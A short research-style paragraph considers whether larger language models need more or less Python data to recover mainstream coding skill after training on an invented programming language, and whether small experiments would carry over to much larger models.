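The effect of model size on how much Python is needed to recover mainstream coding skill matters most for strong models. Larger models might need less Python because they learn more general programming from the invented language, or more because they learn its peculiarities more thoroughly. A small experiment could establish the method, but the amount of Python needed might differ for a model hundreds of times larger.
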